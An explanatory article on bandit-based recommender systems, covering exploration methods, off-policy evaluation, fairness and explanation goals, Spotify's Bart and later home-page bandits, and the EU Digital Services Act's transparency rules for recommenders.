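# Bandit-based recommender systems with fairness, explanation and satisfaction goals: how they work, what they cost and when a simpler method is better

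## How a bandit recommender works, and what fairness, explanation and satisfaction mean here

A recommender system picks the few items a person will see from a catalogue too large to look through, such as the articles on a news site, the songs in a music app or the loans on a lending site. Most recommenders use records of what people click, play or buy to predict what to show next. A bandit recommender also shows some items whose value it does not yet know, to learn how valuable they are. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) retells the story behind it, in which a gambler faces several levers with unknown payouts and can learn the payouts only by pulling the levers.

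Operators first used bandits to get more clicks. Some now also use them to give the people who supply the items a fair share of attention, to explain each recommendation, or to keep users satisfied beyond the next click.

### The feedback loop

A recommender gets feedback only on the items it shows. If nobody saw an item, its lack of clicks is not evidence of whether people would have liked it. Yet when the operator retrains the system on its own data, an item with a poor record gets fewer views, and so fewer chances to improve that record.

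Bad luck alone can make a recommender drop an item that is as popular as the one it keeps. In *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, a talk about Spotify's home page, McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018) consider two items that would each draw a click from 10% of viewers, and suppose that the system shows each item ten times. The two estimated click rates will match only 31.3% of the time. In a further 45% of cases, one item gets no clicks while the other gets at least one. A system that always shows the item with the higher estimate then stops showing the one with no clicks, so it never collects the data that could correct the mistake.

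A worse item can also win this way. In an example from Russo and colleagues, three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the system starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tries the 70% option first and succeeds twice, a rule that always takes the highest estimate will keep choosing that option, because its estimate drifts towards 70% while the untried options stay at 50%.

Retraining makes the problem worse. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with known tastes. They tested six recommenders, including one that showed random items and one that knew each user's tastes perfectly. When they trained a recommender once, users with similar tastes briefly consumed more of the same items, then drifted back. When they retrained at every step,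 on data shaped by earlier recommendations, every recommender except the random one made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without a matching gain in benefit to users. Users whose choices converged most on their neighbours' tended to lose out. The researchers call the cause algorithmic confounding, because the data mix what people like with what an earlier system showed them. The simulated users have fixed tastes and consume exactly one item per step, so the study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect on a real service.

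A newer simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), used real Amazon purchases and listening histories from the music site Last.fm, and varied how often simulated users follow a recommendation. When the team tracked each community over time at a fixed rate of following, individual variety fell at every rate and under every recommender they tried. Comparing only the end states could give the opposite impression, because users who followed recommendations more often could look more varied in what they consumed.

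The feedback loop is not always harmful. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that the loop can bring a good item to more people, but that it is hard to tell an item's quality from popularity the system itself created. Ordinary logs are a poor guide to the difference. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined KuaiRand, a public log from a short-video service that sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with another drawn at random. For the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, they compared normal serving with the random insertions. The average watch ratio, roughly the share of a video that people watched, was 0.336 under normal serving and 0.133 for the insertions. Part of that gap is presumably due to the recommender matching videos to people who like them. But anyone who reads 0.336 as the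 appeal of the videos themselves will overestimate it by a factor of two and a half. The ranking of video categories changed less, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of averages.

### What a bandit does at each step

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure that most later systems follow. When a user arrives, the system observes the context, which is the information it has about the user, the items and the moment. It then picks one arm, an option such as an article, and receives a reward, a number such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. It gets no feedback on the arms it did not pick. It updates its estimates and repeats the process for the next user. The policy is the rule that gives each arm its probability of being shown in a given context, and the propensity of a view is the probability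 the policy gave to the item shown. Contextual bandits use the context, while context-free bandits ignore it.

Exploitation means showing the arm that currently looks best, and exploration means showing another arm to learn about it. Regret, which measures how well a system balances the two, is the total reward that the best arm at each step would have earned on average, minus the total the system earned. If 10% of viewers click the best article and 6% click another, showing the second article 1,000 times adds 40 clicks to the regret. Exploration raises regret at first but reduces later regret if it finds a better arm.

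That delay makes the benefit hard to see. An A/B test, which randomly splits users between two versions of a system, usually lets both versions draw on the same catalogue, so an item that exploration discovers for one group becomes available to the other. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore split the videos as well as the users on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. One group got the usual system, and the other got a version that reserved slots for new and little-watched videos until each had collected a set number of positive interactions. With reserved slots, 119% more videos went on to earn over 100 further positive interactions within seven days. Over three months, around 50% more videos passed thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million positive interactions. These gains came from a plain reserved slot with an ordinary ranking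 model behind it. Su and colleagues note that showing less certain items often lowers engagement in the short term.

### Three ways to explore

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest method. With probability 1 − ε the system shows the item with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it draws one at random from the whole set. With ten items and ε = 0.1, the top item appears with probability 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91 and each other item with probability 0.01. These propensities are easy to compute by hand, which is useful later. However, the random draws pick unpromising items as often as promising ones. In an example from Russo and colleagues, the system has tried one option 1,000 times with 600 successes, a second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third five times with two successes. Epsilon-greedy tests the second and third equally often, even though the second is almost certainly worse than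 the first and the third could still turn out better.

Upper-confidence-bound methods aim exploration at what the system knows least about. They add to each estimate a bonus that shrinks as evidence accumulates, and show the item with the highest total. Li and colleagues extended the idea to contexts with an algorithm they named LinUCB, which gives article *a* the score

score(a) = xᵀθ̂ₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

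Here x is a list of numbers describing the context. θ̂ₐ holds the weights the system has learned for the article by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps weights small when there is little data. So the first term is the predicted click rate for this user. Aₐ is a matrix that starts as the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ with every view of the article, so the square root, which measures uncertainty, is large when few similar users have seen the article. The operator sets α, which controls how much uncertainty counts.

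If the context is reduced to a single constant 1, the prediction is clicks divided by (views + 1), and the bonus is α divided by the square root of (views + 1). With α = 0.5, an article with 99 views and 10 clicks scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A new article with three views and no clicks scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the system shows it next. After eight more views without a click, its score drops below 0.15 and the system returns to the older article. With well-chosen bonuses, the regret of context-free methods of this type grows only with the logarithm of the number of views, whereas epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε keeps losing clicks to its random draws.

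Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a range of plausible values for each item instead of an estimate and a bonus. For clicks, it usually represents this range with a Beta distribution, which has one parameter that counts clicks and another that counts views without a click. A new item commonly starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every click rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After ten views and one click, its distribution is Beta(2, 10), with an average of 2/12, or 16.7%. If the next viewer clicks, it becomes Beta(3, 10), with an average of 23.1%. Otherwise, it becomes Beta(2, 11), with an average of 15.4%. To choose, the system draws one random number from each item's distribution and shows the item with the highest draw. With the three options, this picks the first about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second almost never. Each share is the probability, given the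 data so far, that the option is the best.

Real systems update in batches rather than after every view, and this delay affects the methods differently. An upper-confidence-bound rule is deterministic, so it repeats the same choice until new data arrive. Yan (2022), in *Bandits for Recommender Systems*, a survey of industry practice, describes a simulation at Yahoo in which such a rule beat Thompson sampling when updates came every 10 minutes but lost to it at 30 and 60 minutes. Delay can also hurt Thompson sampling if its starting assumptions are wrong. For example, if an established item has a well-measured click rate of about 10%, a new item starting at Beta(1, 1) will beat it in about nine draws out of ten until the next batch of data reaches the model. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) treats this kind of miscalibration as a serious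 problem, since even a small error wastes many views on a large platform. One remedy is to start new items with a lower estimated click rate. Yan reports that the music service Deezer did better with Beta(1, 99) than with Beta(1, 1). Beta(1, 99) suits a service where typical rates are near 1%, but a new item starting there would get almost no views against the 10% item.

Earlier data can give a bandit a better start. Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, ran Thompson sampling for 25 days in a university quiz game with 713 registered participants. They used answers from previous years' players to group the questions into a few arms and set the starting Beta distributions, then updated once a day. From early to late in the game, the share of correct answers changed more for participants who got the bandit than for those who got random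 questions. So a bandit can run at that scale, given data from earlier groups. Since the control group saw random questions, it is unclear whether a sensible fixed order would have done as well.

### The Yahoo news study

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the most prominent panel of Yahoo's front page, which featured one article at a time from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. In May 2009 Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles on a small random sample of visits. The team tuned each algorithm's settings on one day of that traffic, about 4.7 million events, and compared the algorithms on a further week, about 36 million events. They reduced more than a thousand facts about each user (age band, gender, location, reading history) to membership scores for five groups.

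LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a context-free epsilon-greedy bandit. LinUCB earned 1.795 times as many clicks as random articles, and the epsilon-greedy bandit earned 1.596 times as many. Most of the gain came from using information about the user. A cruder personalized method, which ran a separate upper-confidence-bound bandit for each of the five user groups, reached 1.781. A context-free upper-confidence-bound method scored 1.594, so smarter exploration by itself added nothing when data were plentiful.

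The results changed when the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the traffic. A version of LinUCB that shares what it learns between articles beat epsilon-greedy by 20.1%, and even the context-free upper-confidence-bound method beat it by 9.7%. Still, 1% of that week's traffic is up to 360,000 views, and editors had already narrowed the pool to good articles. All of these results come from replaying logs, not from running the algorithms on live visitors.

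### Judging a new policy from old logs

Replay works because the logged articles were chosen at random. Researchers step through the log one event at a time and check which article the new algorithm would have shown. If it is the one the visitor saw, they count the event and record whether the visitor clicked; otherwise they discard the event. Li and colleagues proved that the remaining events behave like live traffic if visits are independent of one another. With K articles in the pool, replay keeps only about one event in K.

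Showing random items to many people is impractical for most operators. Propensity weighting (also called inverse propensity scoring) works with any policy that has some randomness, if the operator recorded the propensity of each view. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate how a different policy would have performed. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the standard formula, which multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of showing that item, divides by the recorded propensity, and averages the results over all views.

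Suppose a system shows item A with probability 0.8 and item B with probability 0.2, and we want to know how a policy that shows each half the time would have done.

| View | Item shown | Propensity | Clicked | New policy's probability | Weight | Weighted click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | yes | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | no | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.8 | no | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
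| 4 | A | 0.8 | no | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 0.2 | yes | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The old policy earned two clicks in five views, a rate of 0.40. The weighted clicks total 3.125, so the new policy's estimated rate over the same five views is 0.625. The weights correct for B having appeared less often than the new policy would show it. The method's main weakness is that one click can dominate the estimate. Here, a single click on B supplies four fifths of it, and without that click the estimate would have been 0.125. Such estimates are right on average but can vary widely when propensities are small, so they need a great many views. An item with a propensity of zero never appears in the log, so no weight can correct for its absence. The log from a fixed popularity list, which involves no chance, therefore cannot be used to evaluate an alternative.

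Ordinary accuracy tests on logged data avoid the swings but are biased. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites experiments in which new models scored better if they resembled the model that had collected the data. Yan reports a similar result from Twitter's advertising team, where a policy with no exploration did well on a standard accuracy measure but relatively poorly on clicks, while bandit policies did the reverse. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could raise users' utility in the retraining case and make users' behaviour less uniform. They advise operators to at least log what the recommender was doing alongside what users did.

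### Fairness, explanation and satisfaction

The three added goals affect different parts of this procedure. Fairness limits the policy, explanation adds to what the system shows, and satisfaction concerns the choice of reward.

Fairness can apply to providers or consumers. Provider fairness is fair treatment of those whose items the system recommends, such as musicians, sellers or borrowers. They mostly want exposure, which is how often and how prominently their items appear. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains the connection with the feedback loop. If a system recommends the same few items to everyone, users never see most providers' items. Consumer fairness is fair treatment of the people who receive the recommendations, and usually means that the recommendations work about as well for one person as for another.

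Either kind of fairness can apply to groups or to individuals, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to recommend films to 620 people. It measured how evenly good recommendations were spread using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well and approaches 1 when a few people get everything. The best model scored 0.13 between twelve groups defined by gender, age and occupation, but 0.71 between individuals. The groups had similar averages, but within each group some people got excellent recommendations and many got useless ones.

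Definitions of a fair share for providers also differ. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes provider fairness as equal treatment of all providers' items. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) includes a measure that gives a protected group a fixed proportion of the recommendations, which a system can satisfy by placing that group's items at the bottom of every list. The paper calls its choice of measures "somewhat arbitrary" because the people affected had not yet been consulted. A third view, used in bandits that guarantee exposure, ties an item's share to its estimated value. Two items with equal click rates, like the pair described earlier, can then get unequal shares because one had better luck, so the fairness of the shares depends on how well the system has explored each item.

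"Explanation" can mean a label that the user sees, such as the heading over a row of items, or a true account of why the system made its choice. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) makes a related distinction between explanations that a separate method writes afterwards, without reference to the recommending algorithm, and those that come from the algorithm's own workings. Labels can also persuade users. Early research on recommender explanations, which the same paper reviews, found that people were more likely to accept an item with some wordings than with others, and some users report more trust merely because they know that an explanation is available.

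*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A label can fit the user well and still be unfaithful, and exploration routinely produces such labels. Suppose an epsilon-greedy system picks a jazz playlist at random and the page labels it "Because you like jazz". The user may like jazz, but the system showed the playlist because of a random draw. Spotify's Bart system chooses a row's label together with its items and learns which pairings people respond to, not which labels are faithful. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) adds that an explanation could also aim to match the user's own reasons for liking something, but those reasons are usually unobserved.

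Satisfaction is harder to measure than fairness or explanation, because a bandit needs a number soon after each view and satisfaction is seldom available in that form. Operators therefore use a proxy reward, a quick measurement such as a click or a stream that stands in for the slower outcome they care about. McInerney and colleagues question whether the reward their system maximises approximates user satisfaction, and list this among its limits. Surveys are a closer measure, but few people answer them. Su and colleagues counted daily users with satisfactory interactions, using a model that predicts survey answers to decide which interactions were satisfactory. Their measure is therefore also a proxy, though probably a better one than clicks.

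A system can have almost no regret in clicks and still serve its users badly, because regret is measured in whatever reward the operator chose. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues is an extreme case, in which every simulated user consumed exactly one item at every step, good or bad. A count of consumption would have stayed constant while some users got less and less of what suited them.

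## Spotify's home page: choosing the item and its explanation together

Spotify's home page shows playlists in labelled rows, or slates, which Spotify calls shelves. The label over each slate serves as its explanation. Bart, short for "bandits for recommendations as treatments", was Spotify's attempt to choose the playlists and the label together. McInerney and colleagues published the method in a 2018 paper, and Spotify's patent, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, describes how it works.

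The case for personalizing labels is that different people respond to different reasons. In the patent's example, sociable users may respond better than private ones to a label about their friends' activity. People on the move may have little time and do better with a dependable suggestion based on what they played recently.

### Which playlists fit which label

Bart starts from rules that Spotify writes in advance. Given a label and a user, the validity function returns the items that may appear under that label. Under "More like P", where P stands for an artist, the valid items are playlists by similar artists. Under "Jump back in", they are items from genres the user consumed heavily six months earlier. A rule with a blank such as P can produce a separate label for every artist in the catalogue.

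The rules keep the labels truthful in a limited sense, because a playlist can appear under "More like P" only if it meets that label's condition. When a playlist meets several conditions at once, Bart uses a prediction to choose which label the listener sees.

### Predicting whether someone will stream

The reward is 1 if the user streams the playlist and 0 if not. The reward model uses the playlist, the label and the context to estimate the probability of a stream. The context includes the time of day and the user's region, age group and recent listening.

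The simplest version is logistic regression. It adds one weight for the playlist, one for the label and one for each fact about the context, and converts the total into a probability:

r(j, e, x) = σ(θⱼ + θₑ + θₓ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here j is the playlist, e the label and x the context. The drawback is that everybody gets the same ranking. Suppose that, for a typical listener under a given label, a pop playlist has a total of −2.1 and a jazz playlist −2.6, which give predicted stream rates of 10.9% and 6.9%. For a listener who rarely streams anything from the home page, the context might lower both totals by 1, giving 4.3% and 2.7%. Pop still comes first, as it would even for a devoted jazz fan, because a listener's context adds the same amount to both playlists.

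A factorisation machine fixes this by adding a term for each pair of inputs:

r(j, e, x) = σ(θ · x′ + Σ (vₐ · v_b) x′ₐ x′_b), summed over all pairs a, b

Here x′ is a single list of inputs describing the playlist, the label and the context. Each input has a short list of numbers v, and the dot product of two inputs' lists is the strength of their interaction. If "listens to a lot of jazz" and "jazz playlist" interact with a strength of 0.8, the jazz playlist's total for the fan rises to −1.8 and its predicted rate to 14.2%, ahead of pop. Interactions between labels and users work the same way, so Bart can learn that a label suits some people better than others.

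The short lists also reduce the amount of data the model needs. With 10,000 inputs, a separate weight for every pair would require about 50 million weights, and most pairs would almost never occur together in the log. With a list of 20 numbers for each input, the model learns 200,000 numbers for its interactions. The team tried a second-order version, which uses pairs, and a third-order version, which adds triples, such as a specific label over a specific playlist on a specific device.

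### Training as if Spotify had chosen at random

Bart learns from views that an earlier version of the recommender chose, so its data have the confounding problem that Chaney and colleagues simulated. The patent describes a playlist that the system showed to many users under one label and to a few under another. A model trained on the raw log will mainly fit the first label, even if the second draws far more streams. Collecting more data the same way does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

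McInerney and colleagues take as their ideal a randomised trial in which every user would see random recommendations, and Bart reweights the log to resemble one. In training, each view counts in proportion to

weight = (probability under uniform random choice) / (propensity)

In the earlier epsilon-greedy example with ten items, a view of the top item has a weight of 0.1/0.91, about 0.11, and a view of any other item has a weight of 0.1/0.01, or 10. Off-policy evaluation uses the same propensity weighting, but here the weighting is used to fit the model.

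The correction matters most for flexible models. According to the patent, a purely additive model with yes-or-no inputs can fit each label without losing accuracy on another. A factorisation machine shares parameters across inputs, so fitting some labels better can mean fitting others worse, and the weight given to each error affects the result.

### Exploring playlists and labels separately

A simple design would treat each pair of playlist and label as one arm, so 100 playlists and seven labels would give up to 700 arms. If the system explores 10% of the time and spreads those draws evenly, each pair other than the favourite has a propensity of 0.1/700, or about 1 in 7,000. In a million views, each of these pairs would be shown about 143 times and, at a stream rate of 5%, would get only about seven streams.

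In training, each of those few views of a neglected pair counts as much as 6,300 views of the favourite pair, which has a propensity of about 0.9. If three more people happen to press play on a neglected pair, the fitted model can shift noticeably, and the next batch of data can shift it back. The patent attributes this instability to small propensities.

Exploring pairs at random is also wasteful. When the system has found a label that works well for a user, it makes sense to keep that label and try other playlists under it, but a random draw over pairs nearly always changes both. A system that picks pairs separately also cannot build a slate, which has to show several playlists under one label.

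Bart therefore makes two decisions. It first chooses a playlist for each possible label, usually taking the one with the highest predicted reward and sometimes drawing at random from the valid set. Given those playlists, it then chooses the label in the same way. The propensity of the final playlist and label is the product of the probabilities of the two choices. The table compares the two designs with 100 playlists, seven labels and 10% exploration at each decision. For simplicity, it assumes that every label fits every playlist and that the same playlist has the highest predicted reward under every label.

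| Pair shown | Propensity of each such pair, exploring pairs | Share of views | Propensity of each such pair, exploring separately | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite playlist, favourite label | 0.90 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 82.4% |
| Favourite playlist, another label | 0.00014 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 7.7% |
| Another playlist, favourite label | 0.00014 | 1.4% | 0.0009 | 9.1% |
| Another playlist, another label | 0.00014 | 8.5% | 0.000014 | 0.8% |

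When the system explores pairs, 8.5 of its 10 percentage points of exploration go to pairs in which both the playlist and the label are guesses. Exploring the two separately produces about 90 times as many views that test a different label on the favourite playlist, which are the views that show what a label contributes. However, about 18% of views then involve some exploration instead of 10%, unless the operator lowers the two rates. Some propensities also remain tiny, because a pair in which both the playlist and the label are random now has a propensity of about one in 70,000. Such pairs make up under 1% of views, and the patent proposes two further remedies for them. Capping limits how much any one view can count but introduces a small bias, and normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of views.

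To fill a whole page, Bart also relies on the assumption that a user looks at the first card on a slate, may scroll across to the next, and moves down the page in the same way. It therefore fills each slate by drawing one playlist at a time from the remaining candidates, and it orders the slates by the same procedure. Training treats each card as a separate event, and each line of the log records the playlist, the slate, the context and whether the user streamed.

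### The offline tests

The researchers first tested Bart on randomised recommendations, with about 100 preselected playlists for each user, and used propensity weights to estimate how each version would do in an A/B test. They also checked whether labels made any difference, since otherwise there would be no point in choosing between them.

Seven labels each received roughly 140,000 views. A chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if the label had no effect, gave a statistic of 570.67. The paper states a significance level of 1%, but the thresholds printed with the results are for the stricter 0.1% level. For seven labels and two outcomes, stream or no stream, the 1% threshold is about 16.8 and the 0.1% threshold about 22.5. This discrepancy doesn't change the conclusions, since a difference that passes the stricter test also passes the 1% test.

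However, the chi-square statistic grows with the number of views, so a very large value does not mean a very large effect. If the test covered all 980,000 or so views, 570.67 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02 between label and outcome. If 5% of views led to a stream, the labels' stream rates would typically differ from that average by about half a percentage point, or around 10% in relative terms. That difference is worth having at Spotify's size, but a service with a few thousand views a week would struggle to detect it.

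The overall test cannot show whether the labels or the playlists caused the differences, because the rules place different playlists under different labels. The team therefore compared the same playlist under different labels. The stream rate still depended on the label in most comparisons, which is better evidence that wording matters. An exception was "mood" and "focus", which had no detectable difference between them. Perhaps both describe a use for the music and give listeners little reason to think it would suit them in particular, but the test cannot establish that.

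### The live test, and running Bart in production

In the live test, Bart explored 10% of the time and produced over 20% more streams than a home page with a static order. The third-order factorisation machine did about as well as the simpler second-order one, so the added complexity had no clear benefit.

The 20% gain compares the whole system with a page that did not adapt to the listener. It does not show how much came from choosing labels, how much from ordering playlists for each user, or whether exploration was worthwhile. Testing personalised playlists with fixed labels would have isolated the effect of choosing labels. As with LinUCB at Yahoo, most of the benefit may have come from using information about the user. The paper's evidence that labels matter comes from the randomised data, and the live result shows that the combined system works with real traffic.

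Putting Bart into production raised practical difficulties. One was latency, because the system has to score every candidate while the listener waits for the page to load. Features also had to be available both in the training data and at the moment of the request. A summary of today's listening, for example, may be easy to compute overnight from complete logs but impossible to have ready at nine in the morning. The training code and the live code must also process each feature identically. If only the training code counts a skipped track as a listen, the model will make worse predictions without producing any error message.

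Spotify's patent describes a system that handles much of this. A single service turns raw facts about users and items into features for training and live scoring. The system logs those features and the propensity when it shows the page, and later joins them to slower feedback, such as how long the person listened. The live scorer uses a frozen copy of the model while a separate service trains its replacement, and another service evaluates new models offline. Spotify preferred epsilon-greedy to Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds because it was easy to implement and its propensities were easy to compute.

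### Does the label inform, or only persuade?

According to the published abstract, on the conference page RecSys' *Paper Session 1* (2018), explanations are "crucial if users are to understand their recommendations". But the bandit learns "which explanations each user responds to", and its reward includes only the response, not whether the user understood. If one label better explains to a listener why a playlist is there and another draws more streams, Bart will learn to show the second.

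Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, reserve the word "explanation" for a faithful account of how the system chose, and call a reason that is merely plausible a "justification". By these definitions, Bart's labels are justifications. The paper considers seven goals for explanations, including transparency and persuasiveness. Click-through rate is an established measure of persuasiveness, so Bart's reward is close to a direct measure of how persuasive its labels are. The patent lists greater persuasiveness among the known benefits of adding an explanation.

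Balog and Radlinski also showed in an experiment that an explanation can do well on one goal and less well on another. They asked 240 people to describe films they liked and disliked. Crowd workers then recommended films to these people and wrote a short explanation for each, aimed at one assigned goal, and other workers voted for the best. Of the original participants, 107 rated explanations on all seven goals, using a four-point scale. For comparison, they also rated neutral synopses taken from a search engine, which were not written for them and gave no reason for the recommendation.

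When participants judged one film at a time, the neutral synopsis scored 3.12 on making them want to watch the film, against 2.86 for explanations written to persuade. It had the lowest score of all, 2.76, on transparency, meaning how well it helped them understand what the recommendation was based on. A text can therefore make people want to watch a film while telling them almost nothing about why it was recommended. Each score is based on only about 30 ratings, and the difference in persuasiveness could be due to chance, but the difference in transparency between the synopsis and the best explanations is statistically significant.

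Across all the ratings, persuasiveness, trust and satisfaction rose and fell together, while transparency was less closely tied to them. This makes the problem hard to detect with a survey. If people trust the labels that persuade them, a label can score high on trust while explaining little. Even the transparency question measures only whether people feel informed, so a false but convincing explanation could score well on it.

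Explanations written to help a friend make a good decision scored highest in that experiment on both persuasiveness (3.27) and transparency (3.37). Training Bart on streams may therefore favor useful labels some of the time, and the validity rules prevent plainly false ones. "More like P" gives a listener real information about a playlist before they spend any time on it. The objection is only that the label omits how the pair was chosen, which was either for having the highest predicted stream rate or by a random draw.

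Companies also have a commercial incentive to make explanations persuasive. Rotterdam School of Management (2019) summarised work by Phyliss Jia Gai and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, who found that companies can benefit from optimising how they explain a recommendation, at almost no cost. According to Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024), Spotify found that people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when they had context about why it was recommended. Spotify has used Meta's Llama language model to write such explanations. These can hold more than a short heading, but Meta's reported result again measures only engagement, not whether listeners understood the recommendation any better.

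The space above a row of playlists is too small for a fuller explanation of how they were chosen. Spotify's help page lists a person's searches, plays, skips and saves as inputs to its recommendations, along with their age, language, device and general location, trends among other users and the features of the content. Commercial considerations, such as what the content costs Spotify, can also influence some recommendations. In Europe, platforms are legally required to disclose some of this. Many listeners may find it more useful to be able to correct the system, a goal the researchers call scrutability. Spotify lets people mark a suggestion as unwanted or exclude a playlist from their taste profile, the record of preferences that drives their recommendations. It has since presented a version of the profile that users can shape directly, as a step towards more transparent personalisation.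 Listeners who can see and edit that profile are likely to learn more about how the system represents their tastes than they would from a label chosen for its stream rate.

### The limits of Bart and the later home page

McInerney and colleagues listed several limits besides their doubt about whether the reward approximates satisfaction. The model treats the outcome of each view as independent, although a playlist may do worse beside a similar but better one. It predicts an absolute stream rate for each item, but people judge items by comparison, so a model that predicts which of two items someone prefers might be closer to how they choose. The ranking doesn't promote variety. Bart also explores only the 100 or so candidates that an earlier step preselected for each user, so no other playlist can appear. This limits how much Bart can reduce unequal exposure among musicians, the problem the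 talk started from.

The Spotify researchers also advised other teams on when to use their methods. A team that trains a model on data collected by another model may need only counterfactual evaluation, the kind of off-policy estimate described earlier, but a team that repeatedly retrains a model on data the model itself collected should also consider exploration.

Spotify's home page uses more than one algorithm, and the company's later publications describe parts of the page that address some of these limits. *Reach for the Top* describes how engineers took six months to build Shortcuts, a space where listeners can quickly find their current favourites, using a combination of simple rules and learned models. A bandit adds little there, since people tend to replay music they have just discovered and the system already has a record of what they have been playing.

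The newer bandit decides how much of the page should be music and how much should be podcasts. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, start from the problem that Spotify's historical data are mostly about music, and that the share of podcasts people play changes with the hour and the day. The usual remedy, calibration, reorders the page so that its mix matches the user's past mix. Their bandit instead learns which mix to aim for in the present context. Its arms are a limited set of target mixes, which is a far smaller choice than every pair of playlist and label. A separate step then builds the page, adding one slate at a time to maximise

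(1 − λ) × (predicted relevance) − λ × (distance from the target mix)

where λ sets how much the mix matters. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical. For a target of 70% music and 30% podcasts, a page with 90% music and 10% podcasts has a distance of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15.

The bandit explores 1.5% of the time, against 10% in Bart's live test. It also draws its random target mixes from around the user's historical mix, not evenly from the whole set. Drawing evenly often produced pages far from what the user wanted and got more negative feedback. Draws centred on the historical mix gave the model more positive examples and improved its performance. Even at 1.5%, a service with over 600 million users would collect over 9 million exploratory pages if each user opened the page once.

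In an A/B test against calibration to the last 90 days of listening, the share of podcast views that led to a stream rose by 36.6%, and the share for all content by 3.93%. Total minutes streamed rose by 1.28%. The gains for all content and total minutes are smaller than Bart's 20%, but the control here was already personalised, which makes it a much harder baseline than a static order. Spotify deployed the system in March 2025. The bandit's reward is still short-term, and counts a page as a success if the user engages with any slate on it. Feijer and colleagues leave longer-term satisfaction and upper-confidence-bound exploration to future work. Their method does not choose labels, so it does not show whether explanations should compete for streams.

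*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) addresses the restriction to preselected candidates. It describes GLIDE, a generative model that proposes podcast episodes, which the standard ranking model then scores alongside candidates from other sources. In a 21-day test on the home page, with about 20 million views in each group, people listened to more podcasts outside their habits and discovered more new shows, with no fall in overall engagement or user satisfaction. About 34% of the recommendations in the treatment group came from GLIDE. GLIDE widens the pool of candidates without a bandit, but what the ranking model learns about the new candidates still depends on which of them it shows.

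## What users must be told: the European Union's rule on recommender systems

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, a European Union regulation from 2022, requires online platforms to tell users how their recommender systems work. This requirement has applied to platforms run by all but the smallest companies since 17 February 2024, as the technology-law society SCL reported in *Digital Services Act starts applying to all online platforms in the EU* (2024).

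### Who must disclose, and what

*For You AI Recommender Systems and the Digital Services Act*, by the law firm William Fry, quotes the Act's broad definition of a recommender system as a "fully or partially automated system" that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information. This covers both a bandit and an automatic list of the week's most popular items. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores material its users supply and publishes it at their request. This includes a marketplace for outside sellers and a site where musicians upload their own songs, but generally not a shop that recommends only its own stock.

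The compliance firm Prighter reproduces Article 27 in *Recommender system transparency*. The article requires platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. Platforms must explain why users see certain information, including at least the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between several ways of ordering items, they must be able to switch at any time, using a control directly accessible from the part of the page where the items appear. Article 27 does not require platforms to publish the model's weights or give a reason for each item.

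Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises. *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, a page from Bulgaria's communications regulator (CRC), gives the limits as fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million a year. A firm that outgrows these limits keeps the exemption for 12 months, unless it is a very large online platform, with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the regulation as in force. The exemption also appears in the copy of Article 19 in EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors*, which was taken from the official text and last checked in September 2026.

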